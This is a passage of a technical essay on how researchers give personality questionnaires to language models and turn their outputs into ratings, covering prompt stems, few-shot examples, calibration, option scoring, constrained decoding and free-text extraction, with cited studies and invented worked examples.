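| Opening | nothing, "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions" | a general setting |
| Request | "Rate how much you agree with this statement using the scale:" | the topic of the document |
| Scale | five lines, from "1 - Disagree strongly" to "5 - Agree Strongly" | the permitted labels |
| Item | "Statement:" and the BFI item | the thing to rate |
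| Output rule | "Reply with ONLY a single number from 1-5 and nothing else" | a hint that the answer is short |
| Stem | "My rating is" | a gap that a number fits |

All but the last line of this prompt would also suit a chat model. The earlier lines address the respondent, and the last three words begin the respondent's answer. The model is now unlikely to continue with the blank questionnaire, the handout or the forum thread. A few other unwanted continuations remain possible, such as "My rating is based on how I feel at work", and nothing in the prompt prevents the model from writing a paragraph after the number.

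A stem also brings associations from the texts where it usually appears. "My rating is" must be far more common in reviews of films and restaurants than in personality questionnaires, and reviewers often give fours and fives, so the stem could raise the ratings whatever the item says. The published prompt has only one stem for base models, so nobody can tell from it whether this happens. Comparing that stem with another, such as "The number I would circle is", would be an easy test.

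*Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) presented its questionnaire as a multiple-choice test without examples and wrote a separate stem for each model to complete with a letter. The stem was "I think the best description of myself is option" for GPT-Neo and "I choose option" for GPT-NeoX. On a set of about 1,000 items, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX scored between 2.98 and 3.05 on all five traits, and the ratings within each trait had a standard deviation of 1.34 to 1.41. Picking one of five options at random gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

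The match suggests that a stem can produce a permitted label for every item without making the label depend on the item. It doesn't prove that the answers were random, since other patterns can produce the same two figures. Song and colleagues used different prompts and found that the same model chose option A almost every time, which doesn't look like a personality either.

In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022), Caron and Srivastava put a gap inside the item instead of using labels, as in "I am {blank} the life of the party" or "I {blank} get stressed out easily", where a word such as "always" or "never" would fit. BERT, one of the models they tested, uses the text on both sides of a gap. A present-day base model uses only the text before it, so a tester would instead write out the full sentence with each candidate word and compare the sentences'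 probabilities.

Filling a blank in each item with a frequency word produces ordinary English, such as "I am never the life of the party", unlike a statement followed by a digit. The method works badly for items that already contain a negation or a frequency word. For example, "I {blank} don't talk a lot" and "I {blank} seldom feel blue" can become "I never don't talk a lot" and "I always seldom feel blue", which people hardly ever write. A low probability for such a sentence may reflect its awkward grammar more than its meaning. Many of the affected items are reverse-keyed, so the problem affects forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items unequally.

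Serapio-García and colleagues ended their prompts with the response scale and a colon, without examples or a full stem. They either compared the probabilities of the permitted answers (option scoring) or prevented the model from writing anything else (constrained decoding). Both methods guarantee one of five digits as a rating, even when the model would otherwise have printed the next item, in which case the rating may mean very little.

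### Interview transcripts

Another option is to write the questionnaire as a conversation. The document begins with a note that a researcher is interviewing a participant, who answers each statement with a number from 1 to 5. The researcher's first question follows, then the participant's name and a colon. The model supplies the number and usually goes on to write the researcher's next question. The program cuts the text off after the number, adds the real second question and runs the model again.

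A transcript makes clear who is speaking, and after a few items the model's own earlier answers show it what an answer looks like.

Serapio-García and colleagues object to the practice for four reasons. Psychologists treat interviews and questionnaires as different methods, and people's answers to the two don't always agree, for example in assessments of personality disorders. The invented participant is an arbitrary point of view from which to measure a model. A participant who knows that an interviewer is watching may answer differently. Earlier answers also influence later ones, as in any conversation.

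The last objection applies only to a running transcript. A tester can avoid it by starting a new transcript for every item, but the model then can't draw on its earlier answers. The other objections are harder to avoid. A base model has to continue somebody's words, and "a participant in a psychology study" suggests a particular sort of person, quite possibly an undergraduate.

### Worked examples and what they convey

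Few-shot prompting became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3. In one of their tests, the model had to predict the last word of a passage. A base model can't infer from the passage alone that exactly one word should follow, because many longer continuations also make sense. They therefore rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved ones before the real question. GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% without examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Accuracy may have dropped with one example because one isn't enough to establish a pattern.

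A questionnaire item poses the same difficulty, since one digit should follow and then nothing. An invented prompt with three examples might look like this:

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ratings run from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). |
| 2 | Statement: I have a vivid imagination. Rating: 4 |
| 3 | Statement: I leave my belongings around. Rating: 2 |
| 4 | Statement: I am interested in people. Rating: 5 |
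| 5 | Statement: I am the life of the party. Rating: |

Lines 2 to 4 establish the layout of a completed form, with a rating after each statement. A rating has followed "Rating:" three times, so the model is unlikely to put an item number or a comment there.

The examples also show that each rating is a digit, with no decimal point or explanation. They use only 2, 4 and 5, so line 1 is the only indication that 1 and 3 are also permitted.

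Third, the examples show the model that an answer ends after a single digit and a new line. A base model won't stop there on its own. After "Rating: 3" it will probably write another statement on line 6 and rate that too. But because the line break comes at a predictable place, the program can discard everything after the first one.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct labels by replacing them with random ones. Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks usually fell by five percentage points or less. The models depended much more on the layout, the set of possible labels and the kind of text in the examples. This suggests that examples meant to teach only the format of a questionnaire could contain arbitrary ratings.

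Wei and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, that the effect of example labels depends on model size. They reversed the labels, for instance by marking favourable reviews as negative. Small models mostly ignored the reversal and answered as before, while large ones followed the examples and gave the wrong answers. A large base model may well therefore pick up the particular ratings in a questionnaire prompt along with the format, so better models could be more prone to the side effects of examples.

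### The respondent whom the examples imply

The person who filled in lines 2 to 4 is imaginative, fairly tidy and very interested in people. These traits aren't stated in the prompt, but the most likely fourth rating is the one such a person would give.

A simplified model makes the effect easier to see. Suppose that a base model's rating depends on the rest of the prompt only through the kind of person who is answering. The probability of a rating $r$ is then an average over all the characters $c$ who could have written the document:

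$$P(r \mid \text{item}, \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{prompt})\; P(r \mid \text{item}, c)$$

Suppose there are only two characters, one outgoing and one quiet, and they are equally likely without examples. The outgoing one would rate "I am the life of the party" 4.2 on average and the quiet one 2.0, so the expected rating is 3.1. The tester then adds one example, "I start conversations", with a rating of 5. The outgoing character would give that rating 50% of the time and the quiet one 10%. The probability that the respondent is outgoing rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, and the expected rating for "I am the life of the party" rises to 3.8. A second example with the same probabilities raises it to 4.1.

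So two examples chosen only to demonstrate the format would raise the item's expected rating by a full point. An example that both characters would answer the same way leaves it at 3.1. Real models won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it explains why examples from the same questionnaire are the riskiest.

Some researchers use this effect on purpose. *From Five Dimensions to Many* describes a person through 20 answered items, in nearly the same form as lines 2 to 4 above. A base model has no way to distinguish answered items meant to describe a person from those meant to show the answer format.

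The effect can be large even when the examples contain no questionnaire items. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, compiled 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker shows a high or low level of a Big Five trait. In one condition they gave chat models ten of these dialogues, introduced as showing "how people like you have responded in different situations", and then the BFI. The scores of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the trait concerned were as follows:

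| Trait | No examples | Ten examples of a high level | Ten examples of a low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Agreeableness | 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Neuroticism | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

On average, the choice between high and low examples changed the score by 1.9 points out of a possible 4. However, dialogues that showed high openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness slightly lowered the score compared with no examples, instead of raising it. The model's scores on these traits were already very high without examples, and the speakers in the dialogues evidently came across as more moderate.

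These figures come from a chat model that was given examples chosen to express a trait and told to identify with the speakers. Three examples meant only to show a format would probably affect the answers less. But the dialogues contained no ratings, and the speakers' way of talking was still enough to change the model's questionnaire answers.

The same experiment failed with the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Li and colleagues report no scores for this model because, they say, it consistently gave no reasonable answers to the questionnaire after the long ten-example context. They attribute this to its limited ability to follow instructions. The content of the examples may also have contributed. All ten showed a conversational reply of about 55 tokens and none showed a number, which would make the model less likely to answer with a rating. The examples would affect a base model in the same way,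 and it would have no training in following instructions to counteract them.

The examples in this experiment demonstrated a persona, so their failure isn't evidence that examples in general don't work for questionnaires. It provides little evidence about short examples that demonstrate an answer format.

### Frequent and recent labels

Examples can distort a score even if they reveal nothing about the respondent, because their labels influence the model's answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described this effect in GPT-3 on simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Changing only the order of four examples could move accuracy from 54%, close to guessing, to 93%.

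They found three biases behind such swings. The model favoured labels that appeared most often among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and labels that are common words in general. The bias towards later labels could outweigh the bias towards frequent ones. For example, when three positive reviews came before one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

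For the three-example prompt above, this predicts a bias toward 5, the last rating before the real item, and too few ratings of 1 and 3, which never appear as answers. Serapio-García and colleagues mention that base models also pay disproportionate attention to the end of a long input, which was one of their reasons for presenting every item separately.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The tester keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the real input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference that the model still shows must come from the prompt or from the labels. The tester then divides the probability of each label by its probability in the content-free case:

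$$q_k = \frac{p_k / p_k^{\text{cf}}}{\sum_{j} p_j / p_j^{\text{cf}}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of rating $k$ for the real item, $p_k^{\text{cf}}$ is its probability for the content-free one, and the sum rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (Zhao and colleagues rescale with a different function, which leaves the order of the labels unchanged.) The following figures are invented:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
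|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the item | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Probability with "N/A" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| First divided by second | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| After rescaling | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The top answer is 4 before the correction and 5 after it. The model tended to answer 4 whatever the statement was. The real item made a 4 slightly less likely than usual and a 5 twice as likely.

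Calibration moves this item by a whole point if a study reports the top answer, but only from 3.30 to 3.32 if it reports the average rating. The average barely changes because dividing by the content-free probabilities also takes weight from 4 and gives some of it to 1 and 2.

The result also depends heavily on the estimated probability of the rarest label. If the content-free probabilities had differed by just five percentage points, at 0.45 for 4 and 0.10 for 5, they would have matched those for the item. Every ratio would then be 1, and the model would seem to have no preference. It is therefore better to average over several content-free inputs, as Zhao and colleagues did with "N/A", an empty string and a mask symbol.

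In their experiments, calibration improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They could verify the improvement because each review had a correct label, whereas personality items have none. The method also assumes that a neutral input should make all labels equally likely. That is reasonable for a task with two equally common classes, but less obvious for a questionnaire, because people tend to answer some items near the middle of the scale and others near one end. Calibration can remove a preference for a digit, but it can't show how a respondent without that preference would have used the scale.

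Correcting for the model's response to a content-free input doesn't remove the respondent implied by the examples either. That input shows which digit the model prefers when there is nothing to rate, but an outgoing character in the examples affects the answer only when the item is about something relevant, such as parties.

### Do examples defeat the purpose?

Serapio-García and colleagues reject few-shot prompting for personality tests. They argue that examples work by biasing the output, which makes them useless for finding the bias a model already has. They illustrate the alternative with an unfinished sentence about a woman who saw an expert about her stroke. A model trained on medical text might continue with a heart test, and one trained on sports text with golf coaching. This difference reveals the models' biases only because the prompt favored neither reading. If the tester had started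 with an example about golf, both models might have continued with golf.

This is a strong argument against using answered personality items as examples, but a weaker one for leaving examples out, because prompts without examples aren't neutral either. A base model can write as many possible authors, with no default among them, and phrases such as "My rating is" or "You are a helpful assistant" also influence which one it imitates. A good prompt therefore conveys the task while implying as little as possible about the person answering.

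One reply to the objection is to take the examples from outside personality. The five below are invented and use each rating once:

| Statement | Rating |
|---|---|
| A week has seven days. | 5 |
| A year has 52 weeks. | 4 |
| A tomato is a vegetable. | 3 |
| A whale is a big fish. | 2 |
| Ice is hotter than steam. | 1 |

An outgoing person and a quiet one would give these example statements much the same ratings, so in the simplified model above the examples don't change the expected answer. They still show the language model the layout, the labels and where to stop. But they also make the document look like a general knowledge quiz, and "I am the life of the party" has no correct answer to look up. The language model might answer 3 because the statement can't be checked, or 1 because it is false of a computer program.

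Neutral-sounding statements about a person, such as "I own an umbrella", would make the change of subject less abrupt, but they would also reintroduce some personality. Serapio-García and colleagues used everyday details like these to vary their simulated respondents' answers, so such details may not be neutral.

A tester can counter the bias toward frequent labels by using each rating equally often in the examples, which takes at least five examples on a five-point scale. If the examples come from a personality questionnaire, the tester also has to balance the traits after reversing the scores on reverse-keyed items, because a 5 on "I insult people" and a 5 on "I sympathize with others' feelings" describe opposite characters. Even balanced examples describe a person, either one who is average on everything or one who contradicts themselves.

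To counter the bias toward recent labels, the tester changes the order of the examples and averages the answers. Five examples have 120 possible orders, but five orders are enough to put each rating last exactly once. The tester starts with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and moves the first example to the end each time.

The most thorough remedy is to average results over many different sets of examples, but this works only if the sets are biased in different directions. Li and colleagues compared a fixed set of ten dialogues with a fresh random selection for every run. On the 70-billion-parameter model, both methods gave the same average BFI scores, 4.1 for high trait levels and 2.2 for low ones. Every selection came from speakers with the same level of the trait, so their common tendency remained in the average. A tester who wrote twenty sets of examples would have the same problem if they all featured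 pleasant, organized people.

The tester could avoid that by keeping the example statements and drawing new random ratings for each prompt, so that the implied characters differ and tend to cancel out. The results of Min and colleagues suggest that the model would still answer in the right format. But a large model that follows its examples closely might also learn that the ratings are unrelated to the statements, and answer without regard to them. The tester also partly determines the average over random characters by choosing how often each one appears.

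Five sets of examples in five orders make 25 prompts per item, or 1,100 for the 44-item BFI, which is a modest number. The spread across the 25 may be more useful than the average, because it measures how much an answer depends on the examples. The example set could be one more component in the design that Schwager and colleagues used for chat models. That design would also work for base models, since it needs only the probabilities of the options.

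### How researchers have tested base models so far

Studies that give base models answered Big Five items as examples are very rare, if there are any. The best-known tests of base models used no worked examples:

| Study | Base models | Examples | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | six, from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral families | none | the response scale and a colon |
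| *The Personality Illusion* | six, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families | none | "My rating is" |
| *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* | GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, among other kinds of model | none | a stem that ends in "option" |

Other work in the field sometimes uses "few-shot" in a different sense. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) reports results for GPT-4 with four and ten examples on the IPIP-NEO, but the model's task was to identify which trait an item measures and whether the item indicates a high or low level of it, not to describe itself. Its average accuracy on the 120-item version, which measures its knowledge of the questionnaire, rose from 77.5% without examples to 78.3% with four and 79.2% with ten.

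The same paper's own personality test describes a situation and offers four possible actions. The team gave it to four base models and compared the probabilities of the options, averaging over two orderings to reduce the effect of position. Choosing between actions may suit a base model better than rating a statement about itself, because stories about what people did in a situation are common in its training text.

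Few-shot studies of base models are lacking, so when a base model answers a questionnaire inconsistently without examples, the cause is unclear. The model may have no stable tendency to report, or the prompt may not have made clear that a rating was expected. Giving one base model the BFI both with and without examples unrelated to personality would help to separate these explanations. If the examples made its answers more consistent across rewordings of an item, while positively and reverse-keyed items still indicated similar trait levels, the inconsistency would be at least partly due to the original prompt.

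## Turning a model's output into a rating

A model responds to a questionnaire prompt with either text or a set of probabilities, which testers must convert to a number from 1 to 5 to calculate a trait score. They do this in five main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access it needs | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option scoring | the probability of each permitted answer | a probability for every rating | the model's token probabilities | base models, and chat models that answer at once |
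| Constrained decoding | a prompt and a list of permitted answers | one rating, always | control over how the model generates text | base and chat models |
| Pattern matching | freely generated text | one rating, or none | the text alone | chat models that answer briefly |
| Judge model | freely generated text and the list of options | one rating, or none | the text and a second model | chat models that answer at length |
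| Rating open answers | an answer to an open question | a rating that a person or a second model assigns | the text and a rater | chat models |

The same model can get different ratings from the same item depending on which of these the tester uses.

### Option scoring

In option scoring the model doesn't write anything. The tester ends the prompt where a rating should come and looks up the probability of each permitted answer. If $p(k)$ is the probability of rating $k$, the simplest result is the most probable option:

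$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k}\; p(k)$$

The expected rating uses all five probabilities instead of only the largest:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} p(k)}$$

The division rescales the five probabilities so that they add up to 1. They don't do so by themselves, because the model also gives some probability to every other token in its vocabulary. The total probability on the permitted options is

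$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{5} p(k)$$

Suppose a base model produces these probabilities after "I am the life of the party":

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p(k)$ | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| $k \times p(k)$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.20 | |
| Rescaled | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 | |

The most probable option is 5, and the expected rating is 0.41 / 0.12 = 3.42. Both look like ordinary questionnaire results even though $M$ is only 0.12, which means 88% of the probability is on text that isn't a rating, such as a line break or the start of a comment. Dividing by $M$ leaves that 88% out of the expected rating. A model that put all its probability on the five ratings in the same proportions would get the same two results.

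So $M$ is worth reporting next to the score. *Represented but misread* (2026) had base and chat models decide whether a person or an AI had written a text. It recorded this total and excluded from its comparisons any condition where the total fell below 30%, as it does in the example above.

When a model is undecided, as here, a small change of wording can flip the top option while the expected rating hardly moves. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports the opposite case. ChatGPT graded research on a four-point scale, and one call put 90% on 3 and 10% on 4, for an expected score of 3.1. An identical call put 82% on 3 and 18% on 4, for 3.18. The top answer was 3 both times, while the expected score changed slightly. But an expected rating of 3 can mean that the model favours 3 or that it's split evenly between 1 and 5, and you need the full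 distribution to tell which.

Option scoring is easy with a model that runs on the tester's own computer and often impossible with a commercial one. Many companies provide no probabilities, or only those of the most likely tokens. OpenAI's interface returns only the top 20 (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025, *Survey Response Generation*), so an unlikely option may be missing. Counting a missing option as zero has little effect on the expected rating when $M$ is close to 1. But when $M$ is 0.12, several ratings could be missing, and the expected rating would then depend on which ones were returned.

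### Spaces, shared beginnings and long options

The formulas use one probability for each rating, but models assign probabilities to tokens, and one rating can correspond to several tokens.

Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space in front. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. A prompt that ends in "Answer:" could continue with either, and researchers disagree about which token's probability to use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on knowledge questions with 15 models. Every model was more accurate when the space was part of the letter's token, and on one dataset a 72-billion-parameter model gained more than 11 points. Using the token with the space also changed which model ranked first. It improved calibration for many models too, so that, for example, answers given 70% probability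 were right closer to 70% of the time. Calibration is relevant to expected ratings because they are calculated from the probabilities themselves, not just their order.

The space made no difference for digits in the same test, because Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits " 4" into a space and a "4", so the last token is the same under both conventions. But if the prompt ends in "Rating:" with no space, the most likely next token may be the space, with the digit coming one step later. A tester who looks for the digits right after the colon would then find a tiny $M$ and might conclude that the model had no answer. Putting the space in the prompt, or scoring the space and the digit together, avoids this problem. For letters, *Mind the Gap* recommends leaving the space out of the prompt. *Represented but misread* instead adds up the probabilities of the spellings with and without the space.

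Options in words cause a different problem. The IPIP scale runs from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate", and both ends start with "very". The first token therefore can't distinguish the strongest disagreement from the strongest agreement. The tester has to score the whole phrase, multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$P(\text{option}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

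Schwager and colleagues did this for labels such as "x1" that take more than one token. Some labels also begin other labels. The Roman numeral "I", for example, begins "II", "III" and "IV", so depending on the tokenizer, the probability of "I" may include some of theirs. *Represented but misread* accounts for this by also counting the probability that the word ends after the label.

Multiplication favours short options, since every extra token brings another factor below 1. The usual correction takes the average per token (the geometric mean), but it can overshoot. In this invented example, I've treated each word as one token:

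| Option | Token probabilities | Product | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0.20, 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

The first words are equally likely. The product is slightly higher for "agree", while the average is much higher for the midpoint, only because the rest of that phrase is almost certain once it has begun. Single digits avoid this problem, a good reason to prefer them for base models even though the choice of symbol affects the answers in other ways.

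### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding restricts a model's output to a set of permitted answers. At each step, the software assigns zero probability to every token that can't lead to a permitted answer, rescales the remaining probabilities, and picks a token from those that are left. If the permitted answers are the digits 1 to 5, the model writes one of them and stops.

In the example where 88% of the probability falls outside the permitted digits, taking the likeliest permitted digit gives 5, while averaging many random draws at temperature 1 gives about 3.42. For single-token options, constrained decoding is therefore equivalent to option scoring, but it doesn't require the table of probabilities. This means it works with services that enforce an output format but don't reveal probabilities. However, the tester never sees $M$, so they won't notice a case like this one.

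Serapio-García and colleagues used both methods. They ranked the response options by probability for Google's PaLM models, because they had direct access to those models' log-probabilities. Access to the other model families varied widely, so they used constrained decoding for those, with the Outlines software library set to return the most likely permitted option.

Taking the likeliest token at each step and ranking whole options should give the same answer when the options are digits, but may not when they are longer. Suppose "very" has a probability of 0.4, split evenly between "very accurate" and "very inaccurate", and "neither" has 0.3. A program that takes the likeliest token at each step starts with "very" and ends up with an option that has a probability of only 0.2. Ranking whole options would pick the midpoint, "neither". The difference matters little for comparing base and chat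 models, because both models in each pair went through the same procedure. It matters slightly more for comparisons between PaLM and the other families.

The team wanted reproducible results, so they scored the options instead of letting the models write freely. They acknowledge that free generation might give a more realistic estimate of how a model behaves.

Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these methods, with 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. They gave ten open chat and reasoning models descriptions of real respondents, collected the models' answers in eight ways, and compared them with the respondents' own answers. Three methods used token probabilities. Three restricted the output to a fixed format, such as a field named "answer_option" that could hold only a valid option. The last two let the model write freely and then had it classify its own text.

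The restricted formats did best overall, and the token probabilities did worst. The restricted formats also gave more consistent answers when the team reversed the options or replaced their text with letters. In models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement across these versions was 0.74 with the restricted choice and 0.27 with first-token probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Having the model write out some reasoning first didn't consistently help.

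Ahnert and colleagues recommend against token probabilities on this basis. I give that recommendation less weight for personality questionnaires. Most of the gain came from questions about which party or candidate someone had voted for. On the one survey with a five-point Likert scale, the restricted choice did not predict individual answers significantly better than first-token probabilities. They also tested no base models, and they attribute the result to fixed formats resembling the tasks in instruction tuning, which base models have not had.

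### Finding the rating in free text

Many testers let the model write a response and then search the text for a rating. This needs no special access, and it's the only one of these approaches that captures what a user would have seen.

If the reply is just "4", finding the rating is trivial, but simple rules can fail on longer replies. A rule that takes the first digit returns 1 for "On a scale of 1 to 5, I'd say 4", and one that takes the last digit returns 5 for "I'd give this a 4 out of 5". A rule that looks for "agree" also finds it inside "disagree".

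*R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, uses a slightly better rule. It splits each option into its number and label, such as "5" and "always", counts how often each part occurs in the reply, and chooses the option with the most matches. It marks a tie as "inconclusive" and a reply with no matches as "not present".

They also trained a small language model as a judge, which reads the reply and one option at a time and estimates whether they match. The simple rule did substantially better on 484 replies they had labelled by hand, although the judge ought to help with replies such as "neither Option 1 nor 4", which contain the wrong numbers.

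Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, got the opposite result on opinion questions:

| How the answer was extracted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching strings | 55% |
| Mistral 7B as judge, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B as judge, four examples | 72% |
| Mistral 7B trained on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B trained on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

The training data probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues trained their judge on real replies from the models they were testing. Schelb and colleagues trained theirs on replies that they had written from templates and had another model rephrase, and real replies may have looked different. The low score for the untrained judge also matters, because asking a model to sort the replies without checking it against human labels is the easiest way to use a judge. (Mistral 7B is a small model by today's standards,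 and a current one would presumably do much better.)

Rules can extract ratings well enough when the replies are short. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, gave a European social survey to ten commercial models, whose replies were often a single number or sentence. They checked their rules by hand on 127 replies that weren't a bare number and found them 97.6% accurate. But most of those replies were refusals or otherwise invalid, so the figure is mainly evidence that the rules can detect a missing answer, and weaker evidence that they can extract the right rating from a rambling paragraph.

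Asking for a fixed format makes the rating easier to extract. In Schelb and colleagues' test, the extraction rule failed to find an option in 2.0% of replies to a plain prompt and 1.2% when the prompt asked for JSON, a simple format with named fields. For a base model, the rule should search only the text before the first line break.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Option scoring is meant to show which option the model would choose, and Wang and colleagues tested whether it does. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions about public issues, each with its options in ten orders. For every question, they compared the option that had the highest first-token probability with the answer in the text the model then wrote.

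The two differed 66% of the time in the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% of the time in the largest. Some mismatches were refusals, and in others the model started with a pleasantry such as "Sure" and gave its answer later. Telling the models to begin with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six.

Adding an example of the answer format helped less. The example had placeholder options and ended in "Answer: C". With it, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. The single example had shifted the probabilities toward its own label, much as research on few-shot prompting would predict.

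If each of the five options is one token and the model always writes its likeliest token, the two methods must agree when $M$, the options' total probability, is above 5/6, or about 83%. The top option has a probability of at least $M/5$, and no token outside the options can have more than $1 - M$. When $M$ is above 5/6, $M/5$ is greater than $1 - M$, so the reply must begin with the top option. Below that, it may begin with something else, and at 30% a word such as "Sure" could easily be likelier than any option. A cutoff of 30% therefore removes the worst cases but doesn't guarantee that the model would have written the top option.

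*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more stable than first-token answers when the prompt changed, except in the one model whose first tokens already matched its text, where both were equally stable. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared first-token probabilities with the answers from repeated generation and found them highly consistent, provided that the prompt restricted the model to a fixed set of options. This qualifies the 2024 result, but not for prompts that let the model write other text before answering.

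A reasoning model's first token usually begins its reasoning, so testers either read the probabilities after the reasoning has finished, as Ahnert and colleagues did, or insert an empty reasoning block, as in *Represented but misread*.

A base model has no usual way of replying to a user, so there is no usual reply for its first token to misrepresent. A low $M$ is still a warning, but it suggests that the prompt didn't make it clear that a rating should come next.

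### Can scoring create instability?

If option scoring misreads some answers, part of the instability in published results might come from the scoring rather than the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this argument about prompt sensitivity in general in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They gave seven chat models questions from six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and graded the answers both with the usual automatic methods and with a judge model that saw the correct answer.

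On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with option scoring and 0.005 with the judge. The judge also gave a more stable ranking of the four open models, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92, compared with 0.30 for option scoring. On mathematics problems, the automatic method was a program that recognized equivalent expressions, and it did as well as the judge. So the instability came from crude scoring, which a good set of rules could avoid.

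The argument applies to Schwager and colleagues' finding that the form of a prompt often matters more than the persona. They used option scoring, which they call the standard method in the field, and acknowledge that another method might give a different result.

I don't think the scoring method explains all of the sensitivity to prompts. Gupta and colleagues found large differences between prompts using answers the models generated, not first-token probabilities. When Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to a sample of questions under all 12 templates, 27% of the questions had answers that were right under some templates and wrong under others.

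Knowledge questions are also an easier case than personality items. When a model can answer a knowledge question correctly, it usually favours one option strongly, so rewording the question is less likely to change its answer. On a personality item, a model may give 3 and 4 nearly equal probability, so a small change in wording can change the rating. Hua and colleagues also gave their judge the correct answer, which a personality item doesn't have.

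### Forced and free answers

All of this assumes that asking a model to choose from a scale is a fair way to question it. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 statements and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Most earlier studies had added an instruction such as "You have to pick one of the four options" to make models comply. Without such an instruction, all ten chat models often failed to choose an option, and most of the GPT models never chose one.

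The team then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, two models that did comply when pressed, for free text instead. The prompts told the model, for example, to write a blog post giving its opinion of the statement and to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels on 99 to 100% of a sample of 200.

GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when it had to pick an option but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. No statement showed the reverse pattern for either model. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the format must have shifted the answers, perhaps because the models tended to agree with any statement that came with a scale.

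Free-text answers weren't a stable reference point either. Across ten wordings of the writing task, GPT-3.5's answers fell on both sides of 13 statements and Mistral's on both sides of 10, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice version. The two formats are also different tasks. An opinion piece for a podcast or blog has an audience, and a person might well sound different there than on a questionnaire.

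Researchers still disagree about how much the format matters and in which direction. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews the dispute. One study it covers found that answers to closed questions looked increasingly random after a correction for label and order biases. Another found stronger cultural differences between answers without the closed format, and others found the two formats fairly consistent. A study of ten models on the World Values Survey found bias and volatility with every scoring method. The most robust method was sequence perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to a whole stretch of text. These results suggest that using free text doesn't settle the matter.

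The case for the closed format is mostly practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that millions of long answers would take too much computing, and says its results should be read as positions on that particular test. Closed answers are also easy to add up and compare with human data. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) found that only 11 of the simulation studies it reviewed (21%) included any open text, and only 4 relied mainly on it. The practical case is stronger for a Big Five questionnaire than for a political quiz, because the norms and scoring rules exist only for the closed format.

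### Rating open answers: LMLPA

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, went further than most and rebuilt the BFI as an open questionnaire for language models. They turned each of the 44 items into a question about the model's writing and had five psychology professionals review the results. A few examples show how far the items moved:

| BFI item | LMLPA question |
|---|---|
| Does things efficiently | To what extent do you utilise your training dataset to answer questions efficiently? |
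| Is depressed, blue | To what extent do you generate text expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy? |
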